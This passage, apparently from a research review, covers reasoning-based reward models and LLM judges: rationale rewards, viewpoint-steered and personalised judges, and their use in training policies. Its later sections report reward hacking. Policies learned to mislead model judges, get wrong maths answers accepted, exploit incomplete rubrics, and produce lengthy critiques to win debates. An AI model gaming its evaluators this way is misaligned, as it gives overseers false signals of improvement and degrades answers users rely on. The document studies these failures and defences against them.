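Most preference datasets contain labels but no human critiques. RM-NLHF found that rewarding reasons on the pairs with critiques and only verdicts on the rest gave worse results than rewarding only verdicts on every pair. It solved this by training a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human's, and updating that model as the judge changed. By the corrected average, the reward for reasons improved the 7B judge by 1.9 points. With some of the work running in parallel, each training step took 26% longer for the 7B judge and 17% longer for the 32B judge.

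In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen team's reward outside the original study and found no advantage over the outcome reward. Across seven benchmarks, a Qwen3-4B judge averaged 65.9% with either reward, and a 12B Gemma judge averaged 66.6% with the combined reward and 67.4% with the outcome reward. The trained policies were also no better.

But the combined reward could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the outcome reward used all 60,000. Matching the outcome reward with a fifth of the pairs is a respectable result, though it doesn't help a developer who already has all 60,000. The seven benchmarks also didn't include JudgeBench, where the Qwen team had found its largest gains.

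*EnGRICH*'s own method learns from the human critiques to list the key points for any pair, then rewards the judge for covering them correctly. When every sampled verdict is wrong, the method also gives the judge the points it missed and has it try again. The Gemma judge averaged 70.3% with the full method and 68.1% without the reward for reasons, so most of the method's advantage over the outcome reward seems to come from rewarding the reasons.

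### Checking reasons without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that explanations should not be judged by comparison with a reference, because a good explanation can differ from the reference and a bad one can resemble it while making unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, checks whether an explanation's claims are true, cover the important issues and are enough to support the verdict.

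To answer the last question, DeCert uses fixed weights for each kind of task. For code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for instruction-following, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge shows that response A is better on the first two and doesn't mention the others. Even if B were better on the other two, A would lead by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the reasons support choosing A. If the judge had shown only that A was better on correctness, A could trail by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the reasons would be insufficient. This standard seems too strict when only one program works.

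DeCert samples several judgments for each pair of responses. When all of them reach the correct verdict, it trains the judge to prefer the one with the best reasons over the one with the worst. Adding these comparisons to outcome-only training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench.

The method still depends on a language model to list the important issues, so that list acts as a kind of reference. Some evidence also suggests that models are poor at assessing reasons without human help. In RM-NLHF's test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time on its own and 92% when it compared the main points with a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. DeCert may make the task easier by breaking it into smaller checks, but RM-NLHF didn't test that.

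### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

All these rewards assess what the judge writes. A judge could pick a winner from superficial cues and then write a convincing explanation, and rewarding good explanations might only make it better at justifying such choices.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge's explanation changes when the evidence does. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it. With DeCert, the Llama judge updated its assessment of that point in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. In 11.1% of cases, down from 34.0%, it repeated a claim that was no longer true. The Qwen judge also improved.

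This makes it less likely that the judge is giving stock explanations. But the edit changes the response the judge reads, so it could affect the verdict and the explanation separately. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the explanations reflect how the model decides.

Judges give better verdicts after training on reasons, which suggests that the written reasons influence the verdict, but there are other possible explanations. This training also gives the judge more information about each pair and lets it learn from groups in which every verdict is correct. A more direct test would leave both responses unchanged, replace a decisive reason in the judge's explanation with a false one, and let the judge continue to its verdict. If the verdict hardly ever changed, the written reasons would probably have little influence on it. None of these studies reports such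 a test.

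## Training a model to judge from a given viewpoint

A reward model trained on many people's preferences learns one standard for all of them, which works badly when people reasonably want different things. For example, liberals and conservatives tend to disagree about whether the government should do more for people in need, and a judge trained on their pooled answers mostly learns which group was larger. A developer can instead name a viewpoint in the prompt and train the judge to pick the answer that viewpoint favours. Researchers call this *steerable pluralism*, which differs from summarising the whole range of views or matching the proportions in which a population holds them.

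### One question with several right answers

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, give the model a scenario s, a viewpoint d and a set of possible answers. The model has to choose:

the answer a with the highest P(a | d, s)

An ordinary preference judge is not given a viewpoint d, so it must guess what an unnamed, roughly average annotator would prefer. When the prompt includes d, the answer "should provide more assistance" can be right for one group and wrong for another. Each combination of scenario and viewpoint still has a single label, so a program can check the verdict and training works as it does for other judges. The answers here are short options, whereas a reward model usually compares full responses.

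The researchers used two datasets. One, Value Kaleidoscope, has 31,000 scenarios and moral dilemmas, such as stealing food to feed orphans. Each is paired with one or more values, rights or duties, such as the right to life and wellbeing, for a total of 218,000 pairs. The model has to decide whether the value, right or duty supports the action, opposes it or could do either.

OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, with answers broken down by age, gender, political ideology and other features of the US population. Each of its 91,000 examples pairs a question with a group, and the model has to pick the option that the group chose most often.

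### Five methods on the same data

The researchers compared five methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

- prompting the model to reason, with no training
- supervised training on the answers alone
- supervised training on short justifications supplied with Value Kaleidoscope, which the researchers describe as human-written (OpinionQA has none)
- supervised training on synthetic reasoning by GPT-4.1 Mini, which had to justify the correct answer whenever its own was wrong
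- reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 16 chains per example and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen | OpinionQA, Llama | OpinionQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Answers only | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Human-written reasoning | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
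| Synthetic reasoning | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning scored highest in every column. It also beat GPT-4.1, which scored 76.5% and 66.3% when prompted to reason. But most of the improvement came from learning the labels. For Llama, answer-only training accounted for 14.7 of the 18.7 points gained on Value Kaleidoscope and 14.2 of the 18.8 gained on OpinionQA.

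Qwen's lead over answer-only training on OpinionQA was 0.8 points. The researchers report it as statistically significant, but their test treats all 9,000 test pairs as independent. Each question is paired with about 61 groups on average, so the test set probably has only about 150 questions. Getting one more question right for every group would raise accuracy by 0.7 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, rose much more, from 60.5% to 74.4%.

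The comparison is also less controlled for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen's reinforcement learning started from the instruction-following version of the model, while its answer-only training started from the base version. Both Llama runs started from the same model.

On Value Kaleidoscope, the trained judges are weak at recognising when a value could go either way. The published balanced accuracies imply that Llama after reinforcement learning was right on about 89% of the clear cases and 37% of the "either" cases. Accuracy on the "either" cases was 26% with answer-only training and 54% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 did worse overall because it was right on only 81% of the clear cases, which are far more common. A judge that gives a clear verdict on an "either" case would reward a policy for taking sides.

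Reinforcement learning needed fewer labelled examples than the other training methods. With it, Llama matched their validation accuracy using 10 to 20% of the examples on Value Kaleidoscope and 25 to 30% on OpinionQA. The researchers think this is because GRPO makes several attempts at each example. The method doesn't save computation, however, because with 16 attempts per example, a tenth of the examples still produces 1.6 times as many training texts as one pass through the full dataset, and the model has to generate them first.

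### Why synthetic reasoning did worse than none

Training on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning gave lower accuracy than training on answers alone in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the answer has too little weight in training after so much reasoning. Supervised training weights every token equally, and the synthetic chains were 100 or 200 tokens long. A one-token answer gets less than 1% of the weight after a 150-token chain, and about 3% after a human-written justification, which is typically 20 to 40 tokens long.

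This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, which they could have done by giving the answer token more weight. The quality of the chains could also matter. When GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, it then argued for an answer it hadn't chosen, and DeepSeek-GRM's developers found that critiques written this way sometimes skipped the analysis. Models trained on synthetic chains may also follow their own reasoning closely, so that a convincing but mistaken chain leads them to the wrong answer. The researchers' next test gives some support to this last explanation.

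### Whether the chain leads to the answer

To test whether Llama's reasoning supported its answer, the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the scenario and the reasoning, but not the viewpoint. Claude had to choose the answer that best fitted the reasoning. If it chose the same answer as Llama, the reasoning contained enough information to identify that answer. The table shows how often this happened in samples of 1,000 examples from each dataset.

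| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted reasoning | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama, human-written reasoning | 82.2% | – |
| Llama, synthetic reasoning | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted reasoning | 96.2% | 95.7% |

The most accurate version of Llama therefore had some of the least informative chains. Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning taught it to weigh several views, which made its conclusion harder to find. On Value Kaleidoscope, when Claude and Llama disagreed, Claude chose "either" 58.6% of the time, although "either" is the correct label for only 15.9% of examples. The researchers also read 20 of the mismatched chains, and all contained phrases such as "on the other hand" or "with reservations".

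This explanation is doubtful because the match rate on Value Kaleidoscope didn't fall. It was 77.1% with prompting and 77.3% after reinforcement learning. The match rate fell on OpinionQA, which the researchers left out of the analysis because its answer options vary from question to question. They also don't report how often such phrases appear in the prompted chains, so it is unclear whether training made them more common.

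One of the paper's examples suggests a less flattering explanation. Llama is asked whether autonomy supports or opposes pulling a lever to divert a trolley, which saves several people but kills one. In its chain of thought, Llama notes that the victim never consented, then concludes that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations". It then answers "oppose", which is correct but contradicts that conclusion. Llama can still answer correctly because the viewpoint remains in the prompt. An outcome reward doesn't penalise the contradiction, though a rationale reward could.

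Training made the reasoning chains only slightly more offensive. On Value Kaleidoscope, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.05% of them, compared with 7.75% before training and 9.5% for GPT-4.1. Nearly all the flags were for violence, which is hard to avoid when discussing trolley problems.

### What a group's most common answer leaves out

Suppose 40% of a group want more government assistance, 35% want the same amount and 25% want less. OpinionQA's label for the group is "more", although 60% of its members chose another answer. A judge trained on that label learns nothing about the split, and it would be wrong about most members if a developer used it to predict individual answers.

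Training towards a single right answer may also make models worse at predicting disagreement among annotators. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked ordinary models, DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from R1 to estimate what share of annotators would apply a label to hate speech, emotional posts or pairs of chatbot responses. On chatbot responses that had divided the annotators, the R1 models' estimates were off by 24 percentage points on average. Ordinary models were off by 20 points when prompted to reason and by 27 when they answered immediately.

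On divisive examples, the R1 models did worse than ordinary models with prompted reasoning in all five of the study's datasets, but they often did better than ordinary models with no reasoning. The choice of examples also matters, because a model that always guessed close to 50% would do well on divisive ones. On a random sample, the R1 models came closer to the true split in 62% of comparisons. So the evidence that this kind of training hides disagreement is suggestive at best.

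A second limit of the viewpoint experiments is that the training and test examples come from the same source. The researchers kept each scenario or question in only one of the two sets, so the judge couldn't memorise the test answers. But the OpinionQA groups in the test also appear throughout the training data. The results show that a judge can predict a familiar group's answer to a new question, but they don't test unfamiliar groups or different kinds of survey. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled data from the same domain. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, scored only 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope with Llama 3 8B, but it needs no labels to work on a new dataset.

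### Judging for one person

A person's demographic details are a poor predictor of their taste. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PRISM, a dataset of individual people's choices between chatbot responses. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B judge was 52.0% accurate with no information about the user, 53.0% with the user's demographic details and 56.2% with some of the user's past choices.

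Their own judge, P-GenRM, starts from a user's past choices. It writes a short persona, derives weighted criteria for the current question, and scores each response against them. Training has three stages:

1. The judge imitates reasoning written by OpenAI's o3.
2. GRPO rewards it for scoring the preferred response higher, with a smaller reward for covering the preferences that the user stated or that a model inferred.
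3. GRPO continues with a growing share of difficult pairs and a reward for the verdict alone.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for judges built on Llama-3.1-8B. The scalar model was trained on all users' choices together and received no information about the individual user.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no user information | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| The same, prompted to reason | 57.1 | 52.6 |
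| Scalar model, not personalised | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM, stage 1 | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| P-GenRM, stages 1 and 2 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| P-GenRM, all stages | 72.7 | 65.3 |

Prompted reasoning added less than a point, while reinforcement learning in stage 2 added 4.3 and 6.7 points to supervised training. On PRISM, P-GenRM was only half a point more accurate than a scalar model that treated all users alike, despite two stages of training and a detailed analysis of each user. The full version was 2.0 points ahead of the scalar model on PRISM and 5.5 on Chatbot Arena, where the standard errors are about 2 points. Much of P-GenRM's accuracy may therefore come from learning what these users have in common rather than their individual tastes.

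Averaging more judgments raised accuracy, to 75.9% and 68.1% with 16 judgments based on the user's own history and 8 based on similar users' preferences. But 32 judgments based on the user's own history did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%, so the main benefit of using similar users' preferences is that it takes fewer samples.

Other work on inferring users' preferences also favours reinforcement learning. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) trains a model to describe a user's preferences in words. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training raised the model's average score over eight tests from 73.7% to 76.7%, although the effect on individual tests ranged from a small loss to a gain of 10 points. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to reason about a user's persona answered 53.8% of multiple-choice questions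 correctly, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat, which did not have this training.

### Recognising a writer's style

The most impressive figures come from a narrower task. The judge in *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reads one sample of a person's writing, reasons about its style, and scores two other texts by how well they match that style. The researchers trained it on about 17,200 pairs, with reasoning written by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested it on authors who didn't appear in training. The last column gives results for kinds of writing that were also absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs.

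| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | News | Emails and essays | New kinds of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Supervised only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |
| Both | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

Unlike the viewpoint experiments, this study reports separate results for each stage, and the two stages together worked much better than either alone. But special training for the task may not be essential. The 7B version of RM-R1, trained on general preferences, scored between 88.2% and 89.8% on the same tests, and a 70B Llama model without such training scored about 94%.

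The test sets are small, with 773 pairs from a handful of authors. To create matching texts, the researchers sometimes replaced up to six words of the writing sample with synonyms, and some of the mismatched texts were off topic. If the test includes such pairs, a judge could get them right by looking for shared words. Matching someone's style also doesn't guarantee pleasing them, since people enjoy plenty of writing that sounds nothing like their own.

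### Whether the judge uses what it knows about the user

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to separate personal preference from general quality. For one question from each of 2,830 users, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's particular requirements and one that avoided them. Human raters scored both types of response highly for accuracy and helpfulness, but gave the second type only about 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the requirements.

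No judge exceeded 76% on any of the three topics, and reasoning brought no clear advantage. RM-R1's 14B judge averaged 67.8%, while InternLM2, a scalar model half its size, averaged 70.9%. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but the judges in this test received no information about the user, so they could not tailor their judgments to that person. They probably beat chance because a response that meets one person's needs is often better for other people too.

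In follow-up experiments, giving judges the user's past questions made them less accurate. When a separately trained model first turned that history into criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. Judges given the user's true criteria were nearly perfect, so the hard part is working out what the user wants. Similarly, judges on RubricBench did far better with human checklists than with their own.

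A judge trained to read a user's history may still fail to infer the user's tastes from it. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small scalar models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, to read a user's past comparisons before scoring a new response. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history so that it described a user with the opposite tastes. The models kept 86% of the verdicts that had been correct before the swap.

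The models did use the history. On one dataset, it raised the Qwen model's accuracy on training examples from 48% to 97%. On new examples, however, the model scored only 53.3%, compared with 49.9% for a model without the history. The model with the history had probably learned to recognise users by the questions they had asked.

In *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a model that summarises each user, and give the reward model this summary in place of the user's history. When Wang and colleagues retested this approach with their small models, it beat an unpersonalised model by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. Models of that size may be unable to make much use of a summary.

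Their own method turns each past comparison into a small change in the model's weights. With it, 78% of the correct verdicts changed after the swap, and accuracy on new examples reached 75.4% on the dataset where reading the history had given 53.3%. These models write no reasoning, so the result may not carry over to judges such as P-GenRM. A developer could easily run the same test on a reasoning judge by reversing the user's past choices, or replacing the named viewpoint with its opposite, and counting how many verdicts change.

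## Using the trained judge to train another model

On a benchmark, every judge scores the same fixed set of responses. In training, the policy writes the responses, and every update makes higher-scoring ones more likely. A judge that overrates one rare kind of response may lose only a fraction of a point on a benchmark, but once the policy produces that kind of response, training makes it more common.

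### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are good and the judge scores them 7, while 39% are poor and score 4. The other 1% are also poor, but the judge wrongly scores them 9. In a standard idealisation, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k × score), where k grows as training continues, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

| k | Good answers | Poor answers scored 4 | Poor answers scored 9 | Average reward |
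|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 5.9 |
| 1 | 86.5% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 52.3% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 7.9 |
| 3 | 12.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 8.7 |

A small amount of training improves the policy a lot, because at first the judge is right about nearly everything the policy writes. By the last row, the policy is far worse than when it started, even though its reward rose at every step. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy's reward keeps rising without the policy getting better.

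Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe the same pattern, in which the policy's true performance can level off or fall once it has moved far enough from its starting point. They liken the process to picking the largest of many random numbers using noisy comparisons. As the set of numbers grows, the noise tends to have more influence on which one is picked.

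The harm therefore depends on how hard the policy searches. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, which is a mild search. For RLHF, they found high accuracy necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to use the top reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of simply downloading that model.

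Accuracy also counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no harm in training and a few help. For example, if a judge misranks two responses that the policy would almost never write, the mistake has little effect on training. Versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

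A judge's particular weaknesses may matter more than its average score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better policies. A 7B reward model tended to push its policy towards longer answers, while a 72B one kept their length much more stable. In a more extreme case, from the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the policy collapsed under one of two equally accurate judges.

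### Detecting reward hacking

The training reward can't reveal reward hacking, so developers need a second evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the policy answers a separate set of prompts every 20 training steps, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is hacking its reward.

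It doesn't matter if one judge is always harsher than the other, because that shifts its whole curve up or down. A weakness that both judges share is a serious problem, because a policy that exploits it will raise both curves and the check will show steady improvement.

### Training policies with reasoning judges

The most thorough test of reasoning judges in training ran into this problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the reference judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, using about 164,000 examples.

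The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges first learned from the reference judge's own chains of thought, then trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

The 81 is the square of the largest possible error, 9 points. An error of 3 points still earns 1 − 9/81 = 0.89, while a reply without a valid score earns −1.

Malformed replies can dominate such a reward. Suppose four of eight chains predict the right score, three are off by 3 points and one is malformed. The advantages are +0.45 for the correct chains, +0.28 for those off by 3 and −2.64 for the malformed one. Training then reinforces the inaccurate chains more than half as strongly as the correct ones. This may be why reinforcement learning mainly improved the format. Between 5 and 10% of replies were malformed after distillation, and less than 1% after GRPO.

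The Meta and Yale team then used the judges to train the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies. The reward was the mean of the judge's score distribution, and training lasted up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference judge scored each policy on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked its reward, whatever the judge's size. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. The researchers also tried penalising the Llama policy trained with the 14B judge for drifting from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried prevented the hacking.

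Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges received steadily higher scores from the reference judge, with slow gains for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster gains after that. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak, and its policies' scores eventually declined, though less severely than those of policies trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size. A Qwen3-4B reasoning judge that had not been trained on the reference judge's scores produced little improvement.

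The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the researchers read the outputs and found that the high-scoring policies had learned to mislead model judges and had not improved.

This removes the main evidence that reasoning judges are better trainers. The rising scores show that whatever raised the training judge's scores also raised the reference judge's and, for the Llama policies, GPT-4.1's. The evidence against non-reasoning judges is sounder, because the reference judge's scores fell for policies trained with them. Some of the slow early improvement with reasoning judges may be real, but finding out would require human ratings of the policies from that phase.

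### Agreement with the reference judge

The researchers also varied how they built the judges. The table ranks the judges by agreement with the reference judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows how the policies' scores from the reference judge changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell |
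| 8B, reasoning at high effort | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning at medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning at high effort | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning at low effort | 79.88 | Fell |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge poorly predicted the results of training with it. The 14B non-reasoning judge had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning judge, but the policies trained with it received lower scores from the reference judge. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement to the highest in the table, but policies trained with it still hacked the reward. The two 4B judges led to opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than a point.

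Reasoning effort made a large difference. The 8B judges wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Judges that reasoned more had higher agreement, and the reference judge gave higher scores to the policies trained with them.

The Meta and Yale team conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to enough of the reference judge's reasoning. A less encouraging explanation, given what the policies learned, is that a judge that imitates another model's long chains of thought may copy its weaknesses along with its standards. A policy that fools the judge would then also fool the reference judge. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone would have different weaknesses, and the reference judge would detect when a policy exploited them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the policies also fooled GPT-4.1, and none of the judges had learned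 from it.

### The opposite result in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) made a similar comparison and found that policies were usually better when trained with judges that didn't reason. The reference judge, a Qwen3-32B model that also answered without reasoning, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs.

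It then labelled further pairs for Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give only the answer through supervised training, and others learned to reason through GRPO, without distillation. To train a policy, the researchers had it write two stories for each prompt, used the judge to pick the better one, and updated the policy with DPO.

On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. Its lead averaged 126 Elo points across all eight settings, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Two of the seven leads were small enough to be due to chance.

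Even when two judges came from the same training run, the more accurate one didn't train the better policy. A 4B reasoning judge saved after 250 steps, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, with 82.3% accuracy.

In both studies, the judges that did best matched the reference judge in whether they reasoned before scoring. The Meta and Yale study used a reference that reasoned, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. Raychev and colleagues used a reference that didn't reason, and the answer-only judges did best. They suggest that some of this advantage could come from preferences those judges share with the reference.

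A small check with another model, Qwen3-235B, supports this suspicion. The model compared the best policies from two settings on 40 prompts each. Based on the ratings, the answer-only policies should have won about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. They won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In one of the settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line, so a high rating didn't mean varied writing.

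In both studies, reasoning judges trained without distillation did worse than the best alternative. Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning, however, because the reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed in training method.

### Checking policies against correct answers

Studies that use maths problems don't need a reference judge, because a program can check whether the policy has improved. Three studies from 2026 trained policies on a model judge's verdicts and used the correct answers only to measure the result. None of them trained the judge to reason about its verdicts, so they show how policies exploit judges in general.

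In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school maths problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Using stronger judges only partly solved the problem. A 14B judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only when all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

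Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by having it answer with little reasoning, which left more wrong answers for the judge to accept. If a policy is right 84% of the time, the share of accepted answers can exceed the share of correct ones by at most 16 points. When Zhou let the policy reason, the gap was about 9 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment.

The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the solution, without making it commit to an answer first, had left that share at 71.9%. When Zhou used the stricter judge to provide the reward, it accepted no wrong answers throughout training. The method resembles the instruction that reduced GPT-4's marking errors in 2023, but it needs a task with one answer to compare,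 so it would help little in judging short stories.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges that answered only yes or no, in 12 combinations. No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, though the judges accepted more answers wherever Wang measured this. Training the 1.5B policy on the correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so it had room to improve. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with that training.

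Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be harder for the policy to fool by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Late in training, a 7B Qwen2.5 judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. In one answer that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

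In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate as a remedy on much stronger models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on harder maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. With the judge alone, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same policy was also trained as a critic and earned reward when it convinced the judge that a solution was wrong.

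Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak for many steps. This is more useful than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop training.

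The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful argument.

### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

When no program can check the answers, the next best check is a panel of strong judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one for questions about medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A training judge decided which rubric items each response met, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked those decisions.

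When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the reward rose sharply but the panel's scores soon levelled off. The researchers looked at the rubric items that the policy had newly gained credit for at each check. In medicine, the share of this credit that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Common mistakes included giving full credit to responses that met only part of an item or only mentioned the right topic.

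Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

But a stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B, strong judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, as the rubrics required, but less factually correct and less concise. Human raters would have to settle which judgment is right, but the loss of accuracy is worrying in medical answers.

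Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. If the drop gets smaller over training, the policy is learning to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four main runs, this measure of learning peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the weak judge's reward did not indicate that training should stop.

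These risks matter because developers already train large models this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using a generative reward model with rubrics, instead of a scalar one, for tasks that are hard to check. The policy acts as the judge and trains on judging at the same time. Zhou's policy also judged its own outputs, but it had no rubrics and no training in judging, so its failure doesn't show that DeepSeek's design would fail.

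### What the judge costs during training

A judge has to assess every response that the policy writes. The Meta and Yale team used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours. By the team's figures, building a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours. A developer who trains several policies will therefore use far more GPU time running the judge than building it.

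The share is smaller when the policy's own work is slow. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to judge a policy that searches for information over several rounds. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with the judge and 8.8 hours on four without it. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours increased by 66% when the extra GPU is counted.

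In the Meta and Yale experiments, training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise judge when the pairwise judge compared all eight of the policy's responses to a prompt with one another. The pairwise reasoning judge was more accurate than the non-reasoning one (94.8% against 90.0%), but the policy trained with it also learned to mislead model judges.

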